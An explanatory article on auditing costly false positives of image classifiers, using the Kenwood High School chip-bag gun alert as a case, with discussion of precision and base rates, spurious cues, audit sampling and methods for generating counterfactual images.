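# Auditing a classifier's costly false positives with counterfactual images

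## False positives, spurious cues and counterfactual images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as gun or no gun, melanoma or harmless mole. Sometimes it raises a false alarm, reporting a gun or a melanoma that is not there. This can have serious consequences, such as an armed police response or an unnecessary operation. To find out what in the picture set off the alarm, an auditor can make a counterfactual image, a copy changed just enough that the classifier no longer raises the alarm. The difference between the two images is a clue to what the classifier relied on, which is sometimes irrelevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this problem, mentions medical models for diagnosing pneumonia and dementia that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality.

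### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos outside while he and three other students waited for a ride home from football practice. The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia security company, to search their surveillance footage for firearms. They have 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner, which cites the state's later investigation. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that when the software rates an object as likely enough to be a gun, Omnilert's staff review the image before anyone at the schools sees it. The software flagged Allen, and the staff passed the alert on.

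According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a colleague from the county police reviewed it and had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police with guns drawn ordered the students to their knees and found no weapon. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, the police detained all four students and searched one, but the students say that officers handcuffed and searched all four.

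Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. According to The Banner, much of the report concerns how people receive and handle alerts. A user who enlarged the image on a phone screen could easily miss the message that cancelled the alert. The Inspector General recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

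The report also found no racial bias in the software, a finding that Allen's grandfather disputes. According to The Banner, the reason for the finding is that the software does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. This reason is weak because a classifier that receives no information about race can still raise false alarms more often for one group than for another. Determining whether the software does so would require counting false alarms by group.

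On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several others. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the complaint. The complaint alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating, that the officials who cancelled it had recognised a bag of crisps within two minutes, and that the principal later sent a screenshot of Allen to the school's police officer without acknowledging the cancellation. No court has ruled on these allegations. In a statement to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert apologised to the students but defended designing its software to send anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers, saying that missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

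Accounts differ on what the software responded to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image. The Inspector General wrote that the software had not detected a bag of crisps as a threat, and pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Matthews's summary of the same report adds the object's reflective surface. These explanations would require different fixes, and the news accounts describe no experiment supporting any of them. A first test would have been to run the software on a copy of the frame with the bag removed and the hand unchanged.

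### What an alert is worth

A classifier of this kind gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the image resembles the training examples of the target (here, a gun). The operator chooses a threshold, and the system raises an alert on every image whose score reaches it. An alert on an image without the target is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also produces more false positives.

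The false-positive rate is the share of images without the target that nevertheless trigger an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. People mix these up constantly, and the mistake is a serious one, because a classifier with a very low false-positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. Everything turns on the base rate, which is how often the target occurs among the images that the classifier sees in use. With sensitivity as the share of images containing the target that do trigger an alert, the relation is:

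precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all images that contain a gun and set off an alert. The bottom line adds the share that set off an alert but contain no gun.

Suppose a camera system processes 10,000 images a day, one of which contains a gun. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is only 1%. About 100 of the 9,999 harmless images trigger an alert, while the image with the gun triggers 0.9 alerts on average. Precision is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99), or about 0.9%, so a guard who opens every alert will find a gun in roughly one of 112.

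Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase precision only to about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would increase precision to about 8%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, which is less than one false alert a day. These figures assume one gun a day, far more than any school expects. With one gun a year and everything else unchanged, the system would raise about 36,500 false alerts a year and an average of 0.9 correct ones.

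According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the students' complaint cites the Inspector General for the claim that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives. Read literally, the claim means that precision was under 1%, but the false-positive rate could still be tiny. The claim also doesn't quite match what the Inspector General found. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

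If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the software's initial flags ended in a call to the police. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he counted only forwarded alerts, the software itself was flagging about 300 objects a day. The press accounts omit the number of images examined, which is needed to compute the false-positive rate.

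Given these numbers, the alleged 90% rating cannot mean that nine in ten forwarded alerts involve a gun. Alerts with scores that high may be a small and much more reliable group, but someone would have to check that against the outcomes.

CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures for a different technology in Baltimore City, whose school system is separate from the county's. The city's 27 high schools with scanners from the company Evolv handle about 14,000 entries each morning. Roughly 30% of entries, or around 4,200, trigger an alert, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next, up to the time of the report. These are walk-through scanners, not image classifiers, so methods for altering pictures do not apply to them, but error rates can be calculated the same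 way. Because almost nobody carries a weapon, the false-positive rate is about the same as the alert rate, 30%, and precision is close to zero.

The US Federal Trade Commission had already brought a case against Evolv, alleging that its machines had missed weapons in schools while flagging harmless belongings. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that a 2024 settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to offer schools the option to cancel their contracts. Camera systems have no comparable public record of accuracy. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms do well scientifically but that their success in real settings remains unknown.

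### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is an image feature that changes the classifier's score even though it is not valid evidence of the target. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the correct answer and a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has learned a shortcut.

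The survey's running example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can classify most of its training pictures correctly from the background, but it then misclassifies a landbird photographed at a lake. This correlation exists in the world, while others exist only in the data. For example, if the waterbird pictures happened to come from a photographer who signs his work, the signature would predict the label only in that collection.

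A model trained to recognize waterbirds can learn the background instead of the bird, because its training data contains images and labels but no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird. Any feature that predicts the label reduces the training error, and training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to learn or least noisy. A gun detector can fail in the same way. If most of its training pictures of armed people showed a hand held at the hip, that pose would predict the label about as well as the gun, and perhaps better in blurred footage.

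People holding pistols hold their hands in certain ways, so hand posture carries some information about guns. Whether it is a *spurious* cue depends, according to the survey, on the classifier's task. Posture is irrelevant if the task is to find visible firearms, just as the lake is irrelevant to the kind of bird, but it would be relevant if the task were to find people who behave as if they were armed. Somebody has to choose the task, and an auditor should have that choice in writing before looking at any images, since it is otherwise too easy to declare a cue legitimate after finding it.

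### The search for a counterfactual image

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its usual mathematical form. They were concerned with automated decisions about people. Someone whose application for a loan has failed can learn the smallest change, say a somewhat higher income, that would have led to approval, and the lender need not reveal how its model works. For an image x, the task is to find a second image x′ that solves:

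minimise d(x, x′), subject to the classifier's decision on x′ differing from its decision on x

Here d measures the distance between images. For a false positive, x scores at or above the threshold and x′ must score below it. In practice, Wachter and colleagues included the condition in the quantity to minimise, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output, and λ is a weight that is increased until f(x′) is close enough to y′. A computer can then start from x and adjust it in small steps that each lower this total.

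Searching for the nearest input that flips the decision works well for a loan application with five or six entries, but it goes wrong with images. Suppose that a classifier takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and that its raw score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of about 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. Shifting every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score makes a change too small to see, but the effects add up and the score falls by about 1.5. Painting over a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, roughly the size of a bag in a hand, would lower the score by at most 1.2, even if all 1,200 of its numbers changed by the full range. Yet in straight-line distance that painted copy is about 35 units from the original, while the imperceptibly altered one is only about 4. The search will therefore return an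 image that looks the same as the original.

Such an image is an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) argued that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. They held that real neural networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the argument to apply. In their best-known example, the classifier labels a panda a gibbon with high confidence after an invisible change to the picture.

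An adversarial example satisfies the definition above, and it may reflect something real about the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such faint patterns can be true regularities of the training data. But an auditor who wants to know whether the bag or the hand set off an alert learns nothing from two pictures that look identical. For an audit, the definition must therefore also require that x′ differ from x in a way a person can see and describe, and that it still look like an image the classifier could receive in use. Most methods meet these requirements by restricting the search to images that a generator (a separate model or procedure for making images) can produce.

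A saliency map, the more familiar tool for this job, is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier's score. To make the simplest kind, a program computes, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. Saliency maps are quick to make and can settle some questions. For example, if the bright area lies on a photographer's signature in the corner, the classifier is relying on a spurious cue.

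A heat map would probably have settled little at Kenwood. If it had highlighted Allen's hand and the bag in it, that result would have been expected under both the Inspector General's explanation and Omnilert's. The same few hundred pixels contain the shine of the foil, the outline of the bag, the bend of the wrist and the closeness of the hand to the hip, and a heat map can't show which of these properties mattered. Counterfactual images can vary them one at a time, for example by showing a matt bag in the same hand or the same bag in an open palm.

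### Where false positives come from

A spurious cue is only one possible cause of a false positive, and an auditor who forgets this will blame spurious cues for false positives that have other causes.

The harmless object may really look like the target. Omnilert's spokesperson said the Kenwood image closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. If so, the classifier used the right kind of evidence but was misled by it, and sharper cameras might help more than retraining. Human reviewers offer a rough check, since a real resemblance should also fool people who see the same picture. For Kenwood, the check is inconclusive because Omnilert's staff let the image through, but the school system's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes.

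In Oviedo, Florida, a ZeroEyes camera system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun and put Lawton Chiles Middle School into lockdown. Human analysts at ZeroEyes confirm each detection before the company notifies a school, and Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, concludes that this safeguard apparently failed too. That favours the explanation that the clarinet looked like a gun, but the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the way the student held the clarinet played a part.

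Some apparent false positives come from wrong labels. If a reviewer overlooked a gun in the picture, the alert was correct and there is no error to explain. Whether an alert on a replica weapon is a false positive depends on whether the target is "a firearm" or "something that looks like a firearm". Wrong labels in the training data cause a different problem. A model trained on toy guns labeled "gun" will keep flagging toys, because its training rewarded that.

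A low threshold produces false positives even if nothing is wrong with what the classifier has learned. Omnilert's policy of forwarding anything that could be a firearm means accepting many false positives. But if the alleged 90% rating is right, a slightly higher threshold probably would not have stopped the Kenwood alert.

Noise also causes false positives. Scores vary with blur, compression and light, so among 10,000 images a day a few will cross the threshold by chance. One sign of this is that the next frame of the same scene, with the same hand and bag, scores well below the threshold.

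Several causes can also act on one image. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.60 and an image scores 0.70. Moving the hand away from the hip lowers the score by 0.15, and making the bag look less like a gun lowers it by 0.20. Either edit alone cancels the alert, so an auditor who tries only one will find a valid counterfactual but miss the other cause. Whether posture justifies retraining the classifier depends on how many other false alerts would also disappear if the hand were moved, which an auditor can't learn from a single image.

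## Choosing which errors to audit and what to compare them with

To find out how many false positives share a cause, an auditor needs a sample of them and a set of comparison images. The auditor should write down the task and several other decisions before anyone generates a counterfactual image.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a detailed five-stage procedure for auditing medical AI, adapted from a general AI auditing framework. The auditor defines the system's purpose and the harm it could do (scoping), lists the people involved and the foreseeable failures (mapping), gathers the data, the model and earlier test results (artifact collection), tests the system (testing) and decides what to do about its errors (reflection). Work on false positives and altered images belongs to the fourth stage, testing.

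Later practice has focused on repeated checks after installation. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that in spring 2024 began writing a monitoring plan, including a hazard analysis, for each of its algorithms. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) sets out a similar routine for British hospitals. These checks can show that a classifier has become worse, but finding the cue responsible takes further work.

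### Decisions to make in advance

The auditor should record the classifier's version and threshold, since changing either changes which images are errors. The threshold should be the one in use. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes an audit which found that a hip-fracture detector's sensitivity fell at the threshold chosen in advance.

An audit needs to record changes to the imaging equipment and its software as well as the classifier's version number. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of examinations that the AI flagged, to nearly half. The AI had not changed, but it was sensitive to the new contrast and image processing, and the site had to set a new threshold. False positives collected before and after such an upgrade come, in effect,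 from two different systems. A school would need to record camera models, compression settings and software updates for the same reason.

The next step is to decide how much harm one false positive does, and to whom. Liu and colleagues explain that the auditor in the hip-fracture audit ranked risks by scoring each from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. On these scales, a false gun alert that monitoring staff dismiss might score 1 for severity and 4 for frequency. One that brings armed police to a school might score 4 for severity and, if it happens at most once in six months, 1 for frequency. Multiplying the scores gives 4 in both cases, although officers pointing guns at children is far worse than an employee losing a few seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that such numbers are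 only for ranking risks and do not measure safety. They also recommend naming in advance any outcome so severe that it should never occur.

The task determines which cues are legitimate, as with hand posture at Kenwood, but experts in the field have to help list them. For example, dermatologists would recognise the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin and know that it is no sign of cancer. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, cites a study of a skin-cancer classifier that was approved for use in Europe and relied partly on this ink. The investigators found this by comparing the classifier's outputs before and after marking the skin. Cues on which the experts disagree should be listed as undecided.

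The auditor and the operator should agree what result would lead to a fix or to withdrawal. Liu and colleagues describe "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance below which a hospital immediately stops using a device. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of disagreement between AI and radiologists rising from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases, but it lets each hospital set the actual figures. In an audit of spurious cues, the criterion should be about the cues. For instance, the parties might agree to retrain the classifier if one illegitimate cue causes more than 10% of its false positives, and to suspend it if that cause leads to any alert that reaches the police. Between retraining and suspension, the operator can raise the threshold (and miss more targets), exclude the kinds of image that cause false positives, or add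 human review. Withdrawal can also do harm if the classifier was catching things that people miss.

Many products have no plan for noticing such problems. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

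### Logs, trials and held-out data

Deployment logs are a natural source of false positives because they hold real alerts from the real cameras. However, they usually hold only the alerts that someone reviewed, and the review changes the sample. For example, Omnilert's staff filtered out nearly all of the software's alerts before they reached the county's schools. An auditor with only the schools' log would see images that had already fooled or at least worried a person, which are the ones most likely to show something resembling a gun. If the software also flagged shadows or door handles because of some absurd cue, the staff would have discarded most of the evidence.

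A field trial can avoid this by keeping every image, including those that raised no alert. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests starting in "shadow mode", in which the AI runs on real cases but clinicians can't see its results. This also keeps the AI from biasing the labels, since a radiologist who has seen its result may lean towards it. However, trials are short and cover few sites. A two-week trial in June will miss winter coats, and volunteers carrying props don't behave like students waiting for a lift home.

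Held-out data are labelled images that the developer set aside from training. They usually include both targets and harmless images and have better labels than a log, but they often come from the same collection as the training data and share its accidental patterns. For example, if a photographer's signature appears on every waterbird picture in the collection and on no landbird picture, it will cause no false positives in the held-out data, however heavily the classifier relies on it. A set collected where the classifier will be used is better. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* recommends making such a set representative and suggests actively including difficult cases. Those cases help to find failures, but the auditor should keep them separate when estimating a false-positive rate, because they make errors look more common than they are.

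Wherever the images come from, someone has to recheck the labels before counting an alert as false. In medicine, the true label often becomes available late or never, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes. For example, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. At the screening before diagnosis, 8.1% of these cancers had AI scores in the top 1% of all examinations. Anyone who had labelled those images from the screening result alone would have called the high scores false positives.

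A second look by an expert does not always settle whether a model's mark was justified. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed images from four years before diagnosis on which an AI model had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. They classed 23 of 26 images as negative or showing only non-specific signs for one model, and 24 of 27 for another. Some of the marks may have been in the right place by chance, but we can't tell which from the radiologists' classifications.

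An auditor can also wrongly count a score as correct. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers that doctors found after a negative screening. The AI had given ten of those examinations an intermediate or elevated score, but in seven of the ten it had marked a different part of the breast. Those seven scores match the patients' diagnoses, but they do not show that the AI detected the cancers. If a classifier reports a location, the auditor should check it as well as the classification.

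*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* used a stricter standard for its sample of high-scoring images without cancer. It included an examination only if the woman's next two screening rounds were also negative, with up to six years of follow-up. Few auditors can wait that long, and by then the hospital may have replaced the classifier. Checking a gun alert is easier, because footage from a few seconds earlier or later often shows what the person was holding. Two reviewers should judge each alert without seeing the score or each other's answer. They should set aside the images they can't resolve and report how many they set aside.

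### What to compare the false positives with

Suppose that 40% of the false positives from a school's alert system show a hand held at the hip. If 40% of the harmless images without an alert show the same pose, the first figure may reflect only how often students stand like that. An auditor who looks only at false positives can't tell whether the pose is linked to the errors or is just common.

The auditor also needs correctly rejected images, which show how often the pose appears without triggering an alert. Suppose the classifier has a false-positive rate of 1% on 100,000 images without a gun, so 1,000 trigger an alert and 99,000 do not. If the pose appears in 400 of the false positives but in only 5% of the rejected images (4,950), then 400 of the 5,350 images with the pose triggered a false alert, or about 7.5%. Without the pose, the rate is 600 in 94,650, or about 0.6%. This is still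 only a correlation, because students may stand that way mostly near a few bad cameras, which is a reason to choose rejected images from the same cameras and times of day. The auditor also uses the rejected images in the addition test, which adds the suspected cue to them.

In the hip-fracture audit, according to Liu and colleagues, the auditor noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints were unusually common among the errors. This prompted another round of labelling to find all such hips in the data, including those the detector had judged correctly. The detector's error rate on these hips was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

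True positives show whether the classifier depends on the cue even when it is right. If moving the hand away from the hip also cancels alerts on real guns, training the classifier to ignore posture could make it miss guns, and the operator should know this before ordering a fix. For example, Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a chest X-ray classifier that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. The probability that a random image with the condition scored higher than a random image without it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. The classifier had partly learned to detect the treatment, so many of its correct answers came from a spurious cue.

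Near misses are harmless images that score just below the threshold, say between 0.50 and 0.60 when alerts begin at 0.60. They help separate the features that raise scores generally from those that push an image over the threshold. If the hip pose is rare among clearly rejected images but equally common in near misses and false positives, it probably raises scores without determining which high-scoring images trigger alerts, which may depend on blur or chance. Near misses would also become false positives if someone lowered the threshold. To collect them, the operator must save scores for images that raised no alert, and may have to change the logging before the audit starts.

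### How many false positives to sample

If a cue appears in a share s of all false positives, one random false positive lacks it with probability 1 − s, and all n images in a sample lack it with probability (1 − s)^n. The chance that the cue appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − s)^n

If a cue appears in 5% of false positives, a random sample of 59 false positives has a 95% chance of including at least one with the cue. If the cue appears in 1%, a sample of 200 has only about an 87% chance, and reaching 95% takes 299. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is approximately n = 3/s, where s is the share of false positives that contain the cue.

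Many evaluations fall far short of this. DeGrave notes that groups developing COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays reported only one to three saliency maps. If a cue is present in a fifth of cases, three randomly chosen images will all lack it slightly more than half the time.

The formula gives the chance that a cue is in the sample, but the auditor still has to notice it. An auditor may overlook the first floor reflection but become suspicious at the third. The sample must grow to 93 images for a 5% cue to appear at least twice with 95% probability, and to 124 for it to appear at least three times. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Fifty-nine frames of one student walking past one camera are close to a single observation, so the auditor should sample events and take one frame from each.

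Random sampling can miss a problem confined to one place. Suppose one school produces 2% of the false positives, and glare from its trophy cabinet appears in half of them. The glare is then in 1% of all false positives, and a random sample of 59 has only a 45% chance of including it. A random sample of ten from that school alone would have a 99.9% chance. An auditor should therefore stratify, drawing a set number of images from each site, camera and group of people, and then weight each stratum by its true size when estimating overall shares.

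Sites and devices also matter because they leave traces in the image. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites work by Zech and colleagues in which neural networks identified the hospital system a chest X-ray came from almost without error. If disease was more common at one hospital in the training data, a classifier can use these traces as a cue for disease. Stratifying by race, sex and age helps find cues that cause false alarms mostly for one group. For rare and very serious errors, such as alerts that reached the police, the auditor should examine every case instead of sampling.

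### What the auditor can do with different access

The vendor decides how much of the classifier the auditor can see. The fullest access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score. Without the weights, the auditor submits images and receives either scores or only decisions.

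| Access | What the auditor can do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Search directly for edits that lower the score; inspect the model's internals | No method of making counterfactuals, though the training data may remain hidden |
| Scores only | Measure the effect of each edit; identify near misses; estimate gradients from many queries | Exact gradients, the saliency maps based on them, and inspection of internals |
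| Decisions only | Count flips | Near misses, and direct measurement of changes that do not cross the threshold |

Estimating gradients from scores is possible but slow. For an image of 150,528 numbers, changing each number in turn takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original. At one query a second, a single step of the search takes about 42 hours. If the auditor instead varies 500 settings of a generator, a step takes about eight minutes. An auditor who sees only decisions can miss large effects. For example, if the threshold is 0.60, an edit that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.65 doesn't change the alert.

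Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. Vendors rarely hand over the model itself, but Liu and colleagues hold that auditors can get most of the same benefit from black-box access, which lets them run new cases and see the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box results depend too much on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. They add that many black-box techniques for counterfactual explanation do not reliably identify which features cause the output. A developer who knows the test cases could also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

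Their argument is strongest when nobody yet suspects the cue, since gradients can lead the search to edits a person would not think of. It is weaker once the auditor has a cue to test, because measuring whether alerts disappear when the bag is removed requires only good edits and the deployed classifier's outputs. Knowing the weights would not make the count more accurate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the outputs come from the specific system under examination. An auditor of false positives should ask for scores as well as decisions, from the deployed version and with the same image processing that the cameras use.

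## Ways to generate the counterfactual images

Methods for making counterfactual images differ mainly in how they keep the search from returning adversarial examples. Some allow only images that a generator can produce, and others allow only named edits or pieces of real images. These restrictions also limit which cues the auditor can find, because the auditor can't test the effect of a cue that the generator can't produce.

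Most of the research alters images to raise the score of a chosen class, for example changing a picture of a bell pepper until the classifier labels it an apple. To cancel a false gun alert, the auditor makes "no gun" the chosen class. The same method is also worth running in reverse, altering a correctly rejected image until it triggers an alert. Whatever appears in the image as the gun score rises is a candidate cause of false positives.

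### Changing the pixels directly

The simplest approach needs no generator. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, limit how far the image may change and search within that limit for the image with the highest probability of the chosen class:

maximise log p(k | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖_q ≤ ε and every pixel value staying between 0 and 1

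Here k is the chosen class, p(k | x′) is the probability the classifier assigns to that class, and ε is the limit. To compute the distance, a program raises the size of each pixel's change to the power q, adds up the results and takes the q-th root.

The choice of q determines whether the changes spread out or concentrate. Suppose one edit changes 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 each and another changes 200 values by 0.5 each. With q = 1, both have a distance of 100. With q = 2, the ordinary straight-line distance, the spread-out edit has a distance of 1 and the concentrated edit 7.1, so the search tends to make faint changes everywhere. With q = 1.5, the distances are 4.6 and 17.1, so this tendency is weaker. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Boreiko and colleagues found that q = 2 altered the background and q = 1 gave single pixels unnatural colours, and they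 settled on 1.5.

The search moves in steps. At step n, a program computes the gradient, finds the permitted image s that lies furthest in that direction, and moves part of the way towards it:

x_(n+1) = (1 − γ) x_n + γ s_n

Since x_n and s_n both lie within the limit, every mixture of them does too. The fraction γ shrinks as the search goes on. Boreiko and colleagues ran 75 steps from each of five random starting points.

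This works only if the classifier is adversarially robust, meaning its developers trained it on deliberately misleading images, with the correct labels, until faint patterns had much less effect on its scores. With an ordinary classifier, the search reaches high confidence without meaningfully changing the picture. Robust training also lowers accuracy. The robust classifier in these experiments labelled 57.5% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary one of the same design.

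A deployed gun detector is unlikely to be robust in this sense. An auditor could train a robust stand-in on similar data and use it to search for counterfactual images. But the stand-in is a different classifier, so any cue found this way is unconfirmed until someone tests it on the deployed detector.

Boreiko and colleagues ran a test of this kind. When they pushed pictures towards "granny smith", a class of green apples, marks resembling text kept appearing. Of the 1,300 training pictures in the class, 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. The researchers then added the iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures and ran three classifiers on them. Precision for the apple class fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust classifier, from 90.3% to 53.2% for an ordinary, non-robust one, and from 90.3% to 68.3% for a more accurate non-robust one that had learned from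 a much larger collection. If the test set had 30 pictures of the apple, which would fit these percentages, the ordinary classifier's false positives rose from 3 to 22.

The search also exposed a cue in pictures of sharks. Pushing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but pushing it towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training pictures of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver.

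### Moving an autoencoder's code

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, E, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, D, which rebuilds the image from the code. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, search among the codes instead of the pixels. Their method, Latent Shift, takes a chest X-ray x and a classifier f and computes:

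z = E(x), then z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z, then x′ = D(z_λ)

The gradient of the score with respect to the code, ∂f(D(z))/∂z, gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. A positive λ exaggerates whatever the classifier responds to, and a negative λ reduces it. For a false positive, the auditor lowers λ from zero until the score drops below the threshold. The images along the way make a short video. Cohen and colleagues found that diseases showed most clearly when the sequence removed them, which is also the direction used to audit false positives.

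The classifier does not have to be robust, because the decoder was trained to generate X-rays and can't easily reproduce the faint patterns of an adversarial example. The developer can train the autoencoder separately and use it with several classifiers. Cohen and colleagues used one autoencoder to compare two classifiers that detect an enlarged heart, and found that one responded mostly to one side of the heart and the other to both sides.

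Each image needs only one gradient. The code in these experiments had 4,608 numbers, so estimating the gradient from scores, with about one query per number, would take about 77 minutes at one query a second.

The length of the code affects what the decoder can reproduce. With long codes, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. Short codes gave control over the size of the heart, but codes that were too short lost small features such as the ribs. A thin tube or a small printed marker could also disappear. The auditor should therefore run the classifier on the plain reconstruction, D(E(x)), before changing anything. If the alert is already gone, the autoencoder has removed something the alert depended on, and the later images can't show what it was. Cohen and colleagues had two radiologists try to recognise false positives with these videos.

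### Training a generator for one classifier

Singla and colleagues' *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2020) describes a generator made specially for the classifier under examination. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The generator takes an image and a requested change in score, δ. In simplified form, training minimises:

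realism loss + λ₁ × (gap between f(x′) and f(x) + δ) + λ₂ × reconstruction loss

The realism loss is high if the second network recognises the image as artificial. The reconstruction loss is high if the generator fails to return the original image when δ is zero, or to recover it after making a change and reversing it. After training, the auditor can generate a series of images of the same mole with scores of, say, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and look for features that change steadily. DeGrave used a modified version of this generator to audit skin-lesion classifiers.

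Training the generator requires the classifier's gradients and many images, and Cohen and colleagues describe GANs as difficult and slow to train. If the vendor updates the classifier, the auditor has to retrain the generator, because it learned from the old classifier's scores. The generator also learns from a whole collection at once, so it will tend to draw cues that affect many images. It would probably not draw the trophy-cabinet glare that appears in 1% of a system's false positives.

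### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) use such a model to alter an existing picture. Their method, DVCE, adds noise up to the halfway point of a 200-step process, which obscures the details but keeps the layout. It then removes the noise while steering the image towards the chosen class.

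At each step, the diffusion model predicts a slightly cleaner image, with mean μ and variance Σ. DVCE shifts the mean to:

μ′ = μ + Σ ‖μ‖ (0.1 × g_class − 0.15 × g_distance)

The term g_class is the direction that most increases the probability of the chosen class, and g_distance is the direction that most increases the distance from the original image. Both have length 1, so the weights 0.1 and 0.15 have the same effect on every image. Because most classifiers have learned only from clean images, DVCE estimates what the noisy image would look like without noise and gives that estimate to the classifier.

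Even then, the result for an ordinary classifier still resembles an adversarial example. DVCE therefore adds a second, robust classifier and uses its gradient. If that gradient is more than 30 degrees from the audited classifier's gradient, DVCE rotates it to exactly 30 degrees. A small step in the rotated direction still raises the audited classifier's score for the chosen class, at 87% of the fastest possible rate (the cosine of 30 degrees). When the limit was 15 degrees or less, the method often produced no visible features of the class.

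A visible feature in these images might come from the robust classifier rather than the one being audited. Augustin and colleagues tried three robust classifiers with each of three ordinary ones, and switching the robust classifier changed the images only about as much as changing the random noise did. This is reassuring, but they showed it for only two starting pictures. An auditor could repeat the check on a few false positives before making hundreds of images.

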